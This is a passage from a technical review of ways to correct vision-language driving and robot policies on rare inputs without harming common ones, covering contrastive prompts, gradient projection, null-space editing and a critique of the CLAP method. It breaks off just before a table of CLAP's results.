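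Mao and colleagues also found that routing helped. On their three-billion-parameter model, a mixture of LoRAs kept 74.4% of the ability to report important objects, compared with 64.6% for a single LoRA. Adding soft prompts chosen for each question raised this to 79.0%, still a loss of about a fifth.

Routing slows the model because the mixture changes with the input and so can't be merged into the weights. The mixture ran at 22.4 tokens per second, compared with 33.4 for the interpolated model alone. A larger model is another option if the car has enough memory. Without any driving training, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 65.5% on rare objects, but it used 16.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 4.5 and scored only 29.1% on ordinary driving.

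### Gains and losses among rare objects

The overall gain on rare objects hides large differences between kinds of object. These figures are for the images with traffic:

| Object | Original | LoRA | Interpolated | With routed adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 36.2% | 29.3% | 44.0% | 82.5% |
| Full blockages | 38.3% | 16.9% | 41.0% | 69.7% |
| Road hazards, such as potholes | 35.6% | 10.9% | 35.1% | 37.9% |
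| Nonliving obstacles | 30.0% | 11.2% | 33.7% | 22.2% |
| Harmless distractors | 91.0% | 88.3% | 88.0% | 83.7% |

The final model got about 161 more images of living things right than the original model did, and 91 more of full blockages. But it got about 27 fewer images of nonliving obstacles right, and 32 fewer of harmless distractors, such as shadows and plastic bags. A team that treated rare objects as one group would see an 11-point gain and miss both losses.

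The improvements came mostly in cases where slowing down is the right response. The final model's output was to slow down on 84.7% of all rare-object images. In 417 of its 706 errors, the speed was reasonable but the lateral action was wrong, for example a nudge towards an obstacle.

Tang and colleagues argue that the model has not become cautious everywhere, because it keeps its speed on 48.3% of ordinary images. This suggests it reacts to the inserted objects, but it may not distinguish well between them. Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a larger driving model, scored 99.7% on living things and 13.8% on nonliving obstacles, which could come from slowing down and keeping the lane for almost every object. Alpamayo's total on these images was 59.8%, almost the same as the routed model's 60.1%. Always answering "slow down, keep lane" might therefore score about as well, and testing that answer on the rare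 objects would be a useful control.

The four versions ranked in the same order on 75 real photographs of unusual situations. The final model got 46 right, the interpolated one 39, the original 37 and the LoRA 23. The sample is too small to show whether the interpolated model is better than the original, but the results suggest that artificial images did not cause the LoRA's drop in accuracy.

All of these tests score a single decision about a single image. Slowing down is usually an acceptable first response to a fallen tree 30 metres ahead, but the car must then stop or find a way around it. The benchmark doesn't simulate what happens next, so it can't show whether the final model would avoid the tree. Tang and colleagues also tried the method on only one small model.

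## Contrastive objectives that separate rare from common inputs

In Tang and colleagues' driving model, the mixture of adapters did better when its router had labels for the training inputs. A contrastive objective uses labels to train the hidden states, with a loss that falls when inputs from the same group have similar hidden states and inputs from different groups have dissimilar ones. Separating rare inputs from common ones in this way is meant to let a small adapter correct the policy on rare inputs without changing its behavior on common ones.

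### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced the version that CLAP uses. The network turns each input in a batch into a vector z of length one, so z_i·z_j is the cosine similarity of two inputs. The loss for one input i, the anchor, is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a/τ)].

The first sum runs over the positives P(i), which are the other inputs with the anchor's label. The sum in the denominator runs over every input except the anchor, including the negatives, which have a different label. The temperature τ controls how sharply the terms grow with similarity.

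Suppose the anchor is a rare frame, τ is 0.1, and the batch contains one other rare frame and two common ones:

| Input | Similarity to anchor | exp(similarity / 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare frame | 0.8 | 2,981 |
| Nearer common frame | 0.7 | 1,097 |
| Farther common frame | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The rare frame's share of the total is 2,981 / 4,080, or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If training lowers the nearer common frame's similarity to 0.2, its term falls to 7.4 and the loss falls to about 0.003.

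Nearly all of that pressure acts on the nearer common frame. Khosla and colleagues show that each negative contributes to the gradient in proportion to its share of the denominator, so here the nearer frame counts about 400 times as much as the farther one. At a temperature of 1 it would count only 1.8 times as much. This focus suits selective improvement, since a correction is most likely to disturb the common frames closest to a rare one. It also makes wrong labels more harmful, because a rare frame mislabelled as common will probably lie close to the anchor, and training will push hard to separate the two.

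Accuracy also depends on where the loss averages over positives. Khosla and colleagues average outside the logarithm, and moving the average inside lowered their accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 78.7% to 67.4%.

### Stage 1 of CLAP

CLAP applies this loss to a driving policy, separately for each of 42 road segments. Each segment has, on average, about eight rare and 27 common training frames. Zhu and colleagues insert an auxiliary prompt of 50 random vectors between the image and the instruction, then run the frozen policy on each frame. They average the hidden states at the image positions in one layer and scale the result to length one. Each rare frame in a batch is an anchor, the other rare frames are its positives, and common frames appear only in the loss's denominator. Training changes only the auxiliary prompt.

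Averaging over image positions can hide small objects. *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 256 positions for each image tile. If cones occupy eight of them, they contribute only about 3% of that tile's average.

Using only rare frames as anchors probably avoids a known problem with unbalanced groups. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on two classes and varied the share of the smaller one. On plant photographs, the ordinary supervised contrastive loss gave 93.7% accuracy with equal classes but 56.2%, barely better than guessing, when the smaller class made up 5%. It fell behind a standard classification loss at a share of around 20%, close to the 22% of CLAP's training frames that are rare. They attribute the failure to the larger class, whose many positives weaken the gradient until its vectors collapse towards a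 single point. Using labels only for the smaller class raised accuracy at the 5% share to 89.8%. CLAP likewise has no term that pulls common frames together.

Zhu and colleagues also give each rare frame a finer label that combines the speed decision, the lateral decision and the cause, such as slowing and moving out of the lane for construction. Two rare frames with the same label are positives with weight 1. The paper doesn't give a weight for pairs with different labels. If it is zero, training pushes those frames apart, because each still appears in the other's denominator. But a weight of zero doesn't fit their description of stage 1, in which all rare frames on a segment form one positive class.

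### From separated frames to a direction

After training the auxiliary prompt, Zhu and colleagues subtract the mean common state from each rare state and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's first right singular vector is the direction along which the rows have the largest sum of squared components. They compute the first three right singular vectors, but their later equations treat the result, d*, as a single direction. In stage 2, they train a second prompt that moves rare frames along d*.

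This calculation finds a direction that separates rare from common frames only if the rare frames resemble each other. Suppose two rare states differ from the common mean by (1, 3) and (1, −3). The average difference is (1, 0), but the squared components sum to 2 in the first coordinate and 18 in the second. The top singular vector is therefore (0, 1), which describes how the rare frames differ from each other. If stage 1 pulls the two states together so that the differences become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the sums become 2 and 0.5, and the top singular vector becomes (1, 0), which matches the average difference.

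The method thus assumes one dominant kind of difficulty on each segment, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. If a segment contains both a work zone and a partly hidden stop sign, the signal mixes two failures and d* becomes less useful. They suggest dividing such segments by type of difficulty or finding several directions for each.

The method also needs reliable labels. Each segment has about eight rare frames, so one wrong label affects an eighth of the group, and the labels depend partly on the frozen policy's measured error, which can be noisy. Zhu and colleagues also require the rare frames on a segment to lie close together on the map, so a direction that separates them from common ones may encode where the car is instead of what makes the frame hard. If so, it would still mark the same stretch of road after the cones had gone.

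Separation on the training frames is weak evidence that d* captures difficulty. ReCogDrive's hidden states have 1,536 entries in these experiments, and in a space that large, some direction will separate almost any split of 35 frames into two groups, even a random one. For the same reason, a separating direction could still exist in the full space even though Zhu and colleagues saw rare and common frames mixed together in a two-dimensional map.

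Held-out frames would be a better test. Mildenberger and colleagues propose a suitable measure, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that have its label. It explained 69% of the variation in classification accuracy across their experiments, while the usual measures of how tightly each class clusters explained almost none.

### Does separating the frames improve the driving?

Khosla and colleagues used their loss to prepare image classifiers, which have to tell classes apart. A driving policy has to plan a path, but the contrastive loss depends only on hidden states and labels, not on where the car goes.

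Let g be the gradient of the planning loss with respect to a rare frame's hidden state. Moving that state a small distance t along d* changes the planning loss by about t(g·d*), so the move helps only if g·d* is negative. Suppose every rare frame on a segment is in shade and every common frame is in sunlight. Brightness then separates the groups perfectly, but if the planner's output doesn't depend on brightness, g·d* is zero and moving along d* doesn't change the loss. If the planner brakes less in bright scenes, moving a work-zone frame along d* could even cause a crash.

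In 1,536 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.026. If d* were unrelated to planning, a small move along it would therefore have under 3% of the effect of an equally long move along the gradient g. But d* may be better aligned with the gradient than that, because cones both distinguish the rare frames and determine the right path. A team could check by measuring g·d* on held-out rare frames, or by adding small multiples of d* to the hidden states and recording the change in ADE.

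Separation could also help even if d* does not point towards better driving. If the auxiliary prompt doubled the distance between rare and common states, a correction could change half as sharply between them. The auxiliary prompt would have to stay in the input during driving to provide this benefit, and nothing in stage 1 limits how much the prompt itself changes the planned path.

### A possible missing gradient

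Stage 1 may have a more basic problem. Zhu and colleagues place the auxiliary prompt after the image but measure hidden states only at the image positions. With a causal mask, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the prompt can't change those states, and their average h is the same for any prompt. The contrastive loss therefore has no gradient with respect to the prompt, and training would leave the prompt at its random starting values.

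The same would apply to the directional and preservation terms, two of the three loss terms in stage 2. Both measure how far the second prompt moves these image states, so both would be exactly zero. Only the planning loss would remain, and the second prompt would be an ordinary soft prompt trained beside 50 random vectors.

The planning loss would still work, because the prompt can affect the path without changing the image states. Li and colleagues describe ReCogDrive's planner as taking as input the final hidden states of the whole sequence, including the instruction and any inserted prompt. The preservation term could therefore be zero on a common frame even if the planned path moved by a metre.

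This problem is an inference from the published equations, and Zhu and colleagues don't discuss it. They do say that the policy's mask is autoregressive and that this is why they put the prompts before the instruction. The choice of layer may add to the problem. They take the hidden states for ReCogDrive and Alpamayo-R1.5 from layer 0, which in a widely used software library means the input embeddings, before any attention is applied. If they numbered the layers that way, the prompt couldn't affect those states under any mask.

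The argument applies more firmly to some of CLAP's three backbones than to others. One backbone's predecessor, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), puts images first, followed by the car's motion, the model's reasoning and the path, each conditioned on everything before it. A prompt after the images could not affect their hidden states. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a causal mask, but its input alternates instructions, images and past actions over several time steps, so a prompt inserted after an earlier image could affect the hidden states of later ones. Zhu and colleagues use layer 14 for this backbone, so stage 1 might work there.

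A different mask could also restore the gradient. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) let image positions attend to later text in models trained with a causal mask, and accuracy on questions about text in images rose from 32.0% to 38.5% on one benchmark. Under that mask, a prompt after the image would affect the image states, but the CLAP paper doesn't describe changing the mask. The code may instead average over different positions from those in the paper. Averaging over the instruction, which follows the prompt, would be enough to give the loss a gradient.

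Zhu and colleagues report different results when they replace d* with a random direction. If the directional term were always zero, both versions would have trained with the same loss, and only chance or some unreported difference could explain the gap. So either the code differs from the description, or the comparison doesn't measure the effect of d*. Anyone with the code could check this by running one frame with two different prompts and comparing the averaged states, since stage 1 trains nothing if they are identical.

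### Contrastive adapters for image classifiers

An adapter that acts on a model's output vectors avoids this difficulty. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) trained small two-layer networks on the outputs of CLIP, a frozen model that represents images and text as vectors. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the task, by choosing the class description whose vector is closest to the image's. It often does much worse on some groups within a class, such as waterbirds photographed over land.

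Zhang and Ré used images that the frozen model misclassified as anchors. The positives were images of the same class that it classified correctly, and the negatives were the most similar images from other classes. Training pulled hard inputs towards easy ones with the same correct answer. CLAP instead pushes rare frames away from common ones, even when both need the same path. This could remove the overlap that sometimes lets common frames improve too.

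Across nine benchmarks, the contrastive adapters raised accuracy on the worst group by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot classification. Much of that gain may come from training on labelled examples at all, so an ordinary adapter is a fairer comparison. These are the results for four of the benchmarks with one version of CLIP, as worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy:

| Benchmark | Frozen model | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter |
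|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6% / 92.2% | 60.8% / 96.0% | 83.7% / 89.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 74.0% / 81.9% | 36.1% / 94.2% | 90.0% / 90.7% |
| Living-17 (animals) | 6.0% / 86.7% | 70.7% / 94.0% | 62.0% / 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10.02 (objects) | 39.1% / 69.9% | 68.8% / 86.0% | 60.7% / 80.9% |

Compared with the frozen model, average accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell by 2.8 points on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds average includes the group that improved by at least 47 points, so overall accuracy on the other groups fell by more than 2.8 points. The change on Waterbirds also depended on the version of CLIP, with average accuracy falling by 4.0 and 4.6 points for two other versions and rising by 8.9 points for the largest.

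The contrastive adapter had lower average accuracy than the ordinary adapter on all four benchmarks. Its worst-group accuracy was much higher on Waterbirds and CelebA but about eight points lower on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, so the ordinary adapter was better on both measures for those two.

Zhang and Ré also tested the contrastive loss and the special sampling of training examples separately. On Waterbirds, the loss without the sampling raised worst-group accuracy to 75.2% and average accuracy to 94.0%, both above the frozen model. Adding the sampling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.7% but lowered the average to 89.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.5% with the sampling alone and 51.4% with the loss alone, so most of the improvement came from the sampling.

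### Contrastive prompts for robot navigation

In *Learning Adaptive Cross-Embodiment Visuomotor Policy with Contrastive Prompt Orchestration*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also used contrastive losses to train prompts inside a frozen encoder, for a simulated robot that looks for objects indoors. Their method, CAPO, has one prompt for each of eight factors that can change between training and use. Four are lighting conditions, such as brightness, and four are properties of the robot, such as its camera's field of view and the length of its steps.

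For a lighting prompt, the positive pair is an image and a copy with altered lighting, and the other images in the batch are negatives. Training makes the encoder's output similar for both versions, so a change in brightness affects the policy less. A good negative is hard to define for the robot's own settings, and Zhang and colleagues use only positive pairs, which show the same action under different settings. A ninth prompt aligns each image with a text description of the target object.

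CLIP's image encoder has no causal mask, so these prompts can change the output that the loss measures, even though CAPO reads that output from a position before the prompt. This would fail under the causal mask described above.

During navigation, CAPO passes each image through the encoder ten times, once without a prompt, once with the text prompt and once with each of the eight other prompts. A small attention module gives the eight outputs weights that sum to one, and CAPO adds their weighted average to the other two outputs. The weights depend on the image, but every prompt always has some weight, so ordinary images get a correction too, as they do with Tang and colleagues' router.

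Zhang and colleagues report that their policy learned faster than policies trained with earlier methods and performed better under unfamiliar lighting and camera settings. But they froze only the image encoder and the finished prompts, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning with both in place. There was no earlier policy that the prompts could have made worse, so these results measure robustness to new conditions, not selective improvement.

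## Directional regularisation and gradient projection

CLAP's first stage produces d*, a direction meant to separate rare frames from common ones. In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the auxiliary prompt and train another 50 vectors, the performance prompt, to improve the planned path. Let u be the change this prompt makes to a frame's averaged hidden state. The loss is

L = L_plan + λ₁·L_dir + λ₂·L_reg.

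L_plan is the ADE on rare frames. L_dir is −(u·d*), averaged over rare frames, so it falls as those frames move along d*. L_reg is ‖u‖², the squared length of the change, averaged over common frames.

Both terms have a weight of 0.1, so moving the rare frames one unit along d* lowers the loss as much as cutting their planning error by 10 cm. The terms have an effect only if the image states depend on the prompt, and the published equations seem to rule that out.

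### What the two terms constrain

Suppose d* is the unit vector along the first axis of a two-dimensional hidden state. The changes u = (2, 0) and u = (2, 5) both have an inner product of 2 with d*, so the directional term scores them equally, although most of the second change is in another direction. The term encourages movement along d*, but to discourage movement in other directions, the loss would also need a penalty on the part of u perpendicular to d*. The squared length of that part is 0 for the first change and 25 for the second.

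Only the common-frame penalty limits side effects, and it is weak for small changes because it grows with the square of u. If the prompt moves every frame, rare and common, by the same distance t along d*, the two terms add up to −0.1t + 0.1t², which is lowest at t = 0.5. Moving all the frames half a unit therefore gives a lower total than moving none. Moving only the rare frames would lower it further, but that is hard to achieve when the two groups are as mixed as Zhu and colleagues found.

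The penalty also covers only part of what the policy does. It applies to one layer, only on the common frames used in training, and only to an average over image positions, where opposite changes can cancel out. It measures change from the policy with the auxiliary prompt, so it does not penalise any harm from the auxiliary prompt itself. It also treats equal-sized changes alike, whether or not the planner is sensitive to them.

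The directional term and the penalty are both soft, so a large enough gain in planning can outweigh them. At these weights, a half-metre improvement on rare frames would offset an average squared change of 5 on common ones. Zhu and colleagues write that the directional term "confines updates to the contrastive direction" and that the penalty prevents leakage into other directions, but neither claim follows from the loss.

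### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

A hard constraint changes the training step itself, so no gain on rare cases can outweigh it. When the rare-case gradient g_r conflicts with the common-case gradient g_c, gradient projection replaces it with

g̃ = g_r − [(g_r·g_c) / (g_c·g_c)]·g_c.

In the earlier example, g_r was (3, 1) and g_c was (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1 and g_c·g_c is 5, so g̃ = (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). The inner product of g̃ and g_c is zero, so a small step along −g̃ leaves the common-case loss unchanged to first order. Projection reduces the rare-case gain per unit of step size from 10 to 9.8, or by 2%. In general, it reduces the gain by a fraction cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so the reduction is small when the conflict is mild.

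The protection weakens as steps get larger. Suppose the common-case loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction:

| Step size | Rise in common-case loss, ordinary step | Rise, projected step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.9 |

Projection prevents two thirds of the harm from the small step but only 18% from the large one, because it removes the first-order term but leaves nearly all of the curvature term.

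This is a serious limitation for a policy that already handles common inputs well. Its g_c is close to zero, so the direction of g_c in any one batch is mostly noise, and removing that direction protects very little. Once training has moved the parameters by Δ, g_c grows to about HΔ and projection begins to limit further harm, but some harm has already happened by then.

### Gradient episodic memory

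Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used projection to train a network on one task after another. Their method, GEM, stores some examples from each earlier task and computes a gradient on each set at every step. If the new task's gradient conflicts with any of these gradients, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that conflicts with none. GEM still allows steps that improve earlier tasks, which suits a policy that sometimes gets better on common inputs when trained on rare ones.

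The guarantee rests on two assumptions that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state. The loss must be nearly linear over each step, and the stored examples must represent the earlier tasks. Their experiments suggest that both matter. On 20 tasks made from rotated handwritten digits, they measured how much accuracy on earlier tasks changed after the network had learned the later ones:

| Passes through each task's data | Ordinary training | GEM |
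|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 points | +5 points |
| 2 | −25 points | +2 points |
| 5 | −40 points | −2 points |

GEM prevented nearly all the forgetting, but performance on old tasks still fell slightly after five passes. Training a prompt for 100 passes on a few rare frames would make forgetting harder to prevent. Increasing the memory from 10 to 256 images per task raised final accuracy from 48.7% to 65.4% on 20 photo-classification tasks.

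A-GEM, a variant of GEM that needs less computation, uses a single gradient averaged over all earlier tasks. According to *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019), GEM protects the worst-affected task better, but its many constraints can block learning of the new task. Averaging would allow the trade-off between wet and dry roads described earlier. *FOGO* (2026) describes a related problem, in which two gradients can agree overall while an update still erases directions that matter for under-represented data. A driving team would therefore do better to group stored common frames by road type and weather, and constrain each group separately.

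*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) criticises GEM for underusing its memory. GEM uses the stored examples to limit each update step but never trains the network on them. A team that already has the common frames could include them in the training loss.

### Prompt-aligned gradients

Teams often lack access to the data that trained their backbone. *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* (Zhu, Niu et al., 2022) introduces ProGrad, which needs only the new training images, their labels and the frozen model's predictions on them. ProGrad trains a soft prompt for CLIP on a few labelled images per class. For each batch, it computes one gradient from the correct labels and another from the divergence between the prompted model's predictions and the frozen model's. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of the label gradient that opposes the other.

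They tested this by training prompts on half the classes in each of 11 datasets, with four images per class, and then measuring accuracy on both halves:

| | Classes used in training | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary prompt | 72.0% | 61.3% |
| ProGrad | 73.3% | 66.0% |

Averaged over datasets, the ordinary prompt lost 4.6 points on classes it had not trained on, while ProGrad lost none. This is probably the clearest evidence that projection can make a soft prompt more selective, though ProGrad could still have lost points on some classes.

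ProGrad guarantees only that, to first order, a small step won't increase the divergence from the frozen model on the current batch. It guarantees nothing about other images. It also offers no protection at the start of training if the prompt begins as the hand-written wording that produced the frozen predictions, because the divergence is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero. This is the problem described above for policies that already do well on common inputs.

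Applying ProGrad unchanged to rare cases would be a mistake, because the frozen policy is wrong on those inputs and staying close to its predictions would work against the repair. Zhu, Niu and colleagues saw a version of this problem in the images that ProGrad got wrong and the ordinary prompt got right. The frozen model had also got a high proportion of them wrong. A driving team should compute the divergence on common frames, where the frozen policy's plans are worth keeping. It would then need to store some common frames, as GEM does.

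### Null-space editing

Gradient projection protects the loss only over small steps. A null-space constraint requires ΔW·h = 0 for every protected hidden state h, the condition from Cosentino's paper, so the layer's output for those states stays the same however large the weight change ΔW is.

In the earlier lane example, the common frame had the hidden state (1, −0.2). The changes that don't change its path are multiples of (0.2, 1), and the correction (0.5, 2.5) is 2.5 times that vector. Protecting a second common frame, with hidden state (1, −0.6), rules out every multiple except zero, so no correction is possible in this two-dimensional layer. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for corrections.

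A LoRA can meet the condition if its first matrix, A, satisfies Ah = 0 for every protected state h. This approach doesn't work for a soft prompt, because the prompt receives some attention weight on every input.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, applied this constraint to language models whose stored facts they wanted to change. They took the hidden states for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and computed K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix with an eigenvalue of zero are the directions that none of the facts use. A projection matrix P restricts each edit Δ to those directions, so that

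(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

A team needs to compute P only once and can then discard the 100,000 states. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treated those up to 0.01 as zero. The equation therefore holds only approximately, even for the facts in the sample.

They then made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, a language model with eight billion parameters. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits, the model adopted 98.9%, but its score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The best of the other methods they tested scored 61.4% on those related facts, so the constraint helped but still left a large loss. This matters for driving because the common frames most like the rare frame are also the most at risk.

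Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and then tried more edits and other models. On LLaMA3, the share of edits that worked fell from 99% after 2,000 edits to 49% after 5,000, and the score on related facts fell from 69% to 49%. They suggest that the available directions may have run out. But that would not explain the results on GPT-J, which fell to 48% at 5,000 edits and was back at 98% at 10,000. They leave open whether that recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, so the 5,000-edit threshold is uncertain.

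The method also depended on the architecture. It worked on Qwen2.5 but adopted only 45% of edits on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalisation step after the edited layer, which rescales the change in a way the method's equations don't account for. A team using null-space editing on a VLA would have to check for steps like this.

### Using curvature instead

Keeping a layer's output fixed is stricter than necessary, because some changes to that output don't affect the model's final output. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) restricts the change to directions in which the loss on a reference dataset is nearly flat. It proves that, for a single layer, these include every direction that AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows. Its method also addresses gradient projection's weakness near a minimum, because curvature still identifies the harmful directions when the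 gradient is zero.

The method stores statistics of each layer's inputs and gradients rather than the full curvature matrix, which is far too large to store. As few as 100 reference examples were enough to preserve most general abilities. The method's curvature estimate ignores interactions between layers and becomes outdated as the weights change. In a small test on image classification, Ikram and colleagues recalculated the safe directions whenever the parameters changed by more than 25%.

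They made 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to a version of LLaMA3 trained to follow instructions. These are the results for AlphaEdit and for the version of CrispEdit that also makes its edits in sequence. The original model scored 73.5% on the mathematics test:

| Source of edits | Edits that worked, AlphaEdit | Edits that worked, CrispEdit | Mathematics, AlphaEdit | Mathematics, CrispEdit |
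|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 48.1% | 72.8% | 45.5% | 74.0% |
| CounterFact | 50.5% | 39.1% | 37.5% | 73.0% |
| WikiBigEdit | 73.9% | 40.8% | 58.0% | 73.0% |

CrispEdit preserved mathematics performance almost perfectly, while AlphaEdit lost between 15 and 36 points. But more of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded on two of the three datasets.

AlphaEdit's losses here are larger than in Suresh and Hariharan's tests, where its scores on six general language tasks were still stable after the same number of edits. Ikram and colleagues tested whether edits worked by having the model write out its answers, whereas the AlphaEdit scores above compare the probabilities of two given answers. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text despite good probability scores, though they could not rule out a fault in the code. For a driving policy, the equivalent of writing out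 answers would be a closed-loop test.

### Projection in robot policies

In *AEGIS*, Singh (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to control a robot, using gradient projection to try to preserve the model's ability to answer questions about images. The policy was not frozen, because Singh trained the backbone's language layers as well as the new action module.

AEGIS stores only the mean and variance of each layer's hidden states, measured on 3,000 image questions. During robot training, it computes the gradient that would bring the current mean and variance back towards the stored ones and, layer by layer, removes any conflicting part of the robot gradient. Accuracy on a set of image questions went from 60.15% before training to 60.23% after. Ordinary fine-tuning doubled the loss on held-out questions within 300 steps. Projection removed only 0.62% of the gradient's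 squared length per step, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about −0.08 if every layer conflicted. Small pushes in the same harmful direction can still add up over thousands of steps.

However, a mean and a variance only roughly summarise what a policy does. Two common inputs could swap hidden states without changing the mean or the variance. AEGIS also compares statistics from robot images with statistics from ordinary image questions, and these would differ even if the model had not changed. The good result on image questions therefore doesn't show that AEGIS would protect a robot's skill at familiar tasks.

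Different parts of a VLA may need different constraints. *OrthoSkillVLA* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods for applying one constraint to the whole model, and uses separate constraints for the vision-language model and the part that produces actions.

Large policies may need less protection than these methods assume. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained VLAs on one task after another by reinforcement learning, with no special protection, and found little forgetting. It attributes this to the vast null space of large models, where most changes barely affect earlier knowledge. But the models forgot far more when the same study used supervised training. A vast null space evidently doesn't prevent forgetting if the training gradient points in a harmful direction. Adapters trained on demonstrations or recorded paths, such as CLAP's prompts, also use supervised training.

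### Editing selected features

The methods above protect directions computed from gradients or from all the hidden states. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead selects a few internal features linked to one kind of failure. In this failure, which the paper calls state hallucination, a robot closes its gripper on empty air and then carries on as if it were holding the object.

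They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a list of 4,096 features, of which at most 100 are active at once. They then compared how active each feature was in failures with hallucination, other failures and clean successes, separately for regions of the image such as the gripper and the target object. Their method, SOUL, selects the five feature-region pairs most associated with hallucination and the five most associated with success. Its loss is

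L = (average squared activation of the hallucination features) − λ·(average activation of the success features).

The first average is over failures with hallucination and the second is over clean successes. The loss doesn't include the robot's actions. Like CLAP's directional term, it rewards movement only in chosen directions, so thousands of other features can change without increasing the loss. The second term rewards the success features for becoming more active than they were, so it isn't a preservation term either.

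In SOUL, Lee and colleagues train LoRAs, which change the weights the running policy uses but leave the original weights frozen. The original policy is therefore guaranteed to be preserved only when the LoRAs are switched off. Lee and colleagues loosely describe SOUL as modifying the policy's parameters.

SOUL raised OpenVLA's success rate from 26.0% to 58.0% on one simulated benchmark, and π0.5's from 41.9% to 54.3% on another. The share of attempts with a hallucination fell from 70.0% to 44.0% for OpenVLA and from 40.0% to 22.9% for π0.5. The only other unlearning method in the comparison was a weak baseline that trained the policy to avoid its actions in failed attempts, and it reduced success to 0% and 4.8%. *VLA-Forget* (2026) had already proposed a more careful unlearning method for VLAs, with a term to protect behaviour worth keeping. Removing that term lowered the method's score for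 retained behaviour from 91 to 80.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much good behaviour SOUL lost, which few studies of robot policies do. SOUL preserved 89% of previously good behaviour, averaged over successful attempts and individual steps without hallucination, and turned 40% of failed attempts into successes. Some of the 11% loss may be noise, because the study doesn't report how often the original policy repeats its own successes.

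These rates suit a policy that fails most of the time. Suppose a policy succeeds on 95% of inputs, and an adapter preserves 89% of its successes and repairs 40% of its failures. The overall success rate would fall to about 87% (0.89 × 95 + 0.40 × 5). To break even at the same repair rate, the adapter would have to preserve about 98% of the successes.

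## The CLAP driving experiments

Zhu and colleagues published CLAP in May 2026. It combines soft prompts, a contrastive objective and directional regularisation, and gives each stretch of road its own pair of prompts. They envisage connected cars uploading recordings of difficult places to a central server, which would train the prompts. Other cars would download the pair for a place when they reach it. The experiments test only the prompts, on recorded drives from NAVSIM.

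### One prompt for each place

The pilot described earlier used ReCogDrive to compare one ordinary soft prompt shared by four road segments with separate prompts for each segment. The shared prompt cut the ADE on rare frames from 1.585 m to 1.430 m, and the separate prompts cut it to 1.317 m. According to the paper's text, the shared prompt made common frames worse and the separate prompts made them better, but the chart's caption describes the two approaches as equal on common frames.

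Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the places, but the shared prompt was also the same length as each separate one, so it had a quarter as many vectors per place. Training a shared prompt four times as long would show how much of the gap comes from prompt length.

Their other evidence for working place by place is a set of t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that near neighbours stay close. In all three policies they studied, frames from the same place formed a cluster, and rare and common frames were mixed together within each place. Neither pattern is strong evidence. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data that barely cluster. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) gives an example where t-SNE correctly separates two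 groups of points but loses the structure inside each. Rare and common frames could therefore look mixed in the plots and still be easy to tell apart in the full space. The clusters may also form simply because frames recorded half a second apart on the same street look alike.

### How the frames were labelled

The main experiments cover 42 segments, most of them chosen because they contain work zones, complex stop-sign junctions or similar difficulties. Each segment has three training drives of six or seven seconds. These drives contain 1,440 frames in total, 323 of them rare. The test set has 3,810 frames from the same segments, 1,664 of them rare.

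To label the frames, Zhu and colleagues gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 the front-camera images, the car's speed and changes of heading, and brief notes about the map. The model flagged stretches that required a non-trivial decision. Zhu and colleagues then applied the 0.5 m error threshold described earlier. In the remaining stretches, they moved any frame with below-average error back to the common group.

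This procedure finds frames that are both meaningful and difficult for the frozen policy. But CLAP also applies it to the test frames, so the test labels depend partly on the policy's errors on those frames.

### Results for three policies

They compared CLAP with two simpler methods. One adds a written hint, such as a warning of a construction zone ahead, and the other trains an ordinary soft prompt on rare frames with no protection for common ones. The table gives ADE in metres over a four-second plan:

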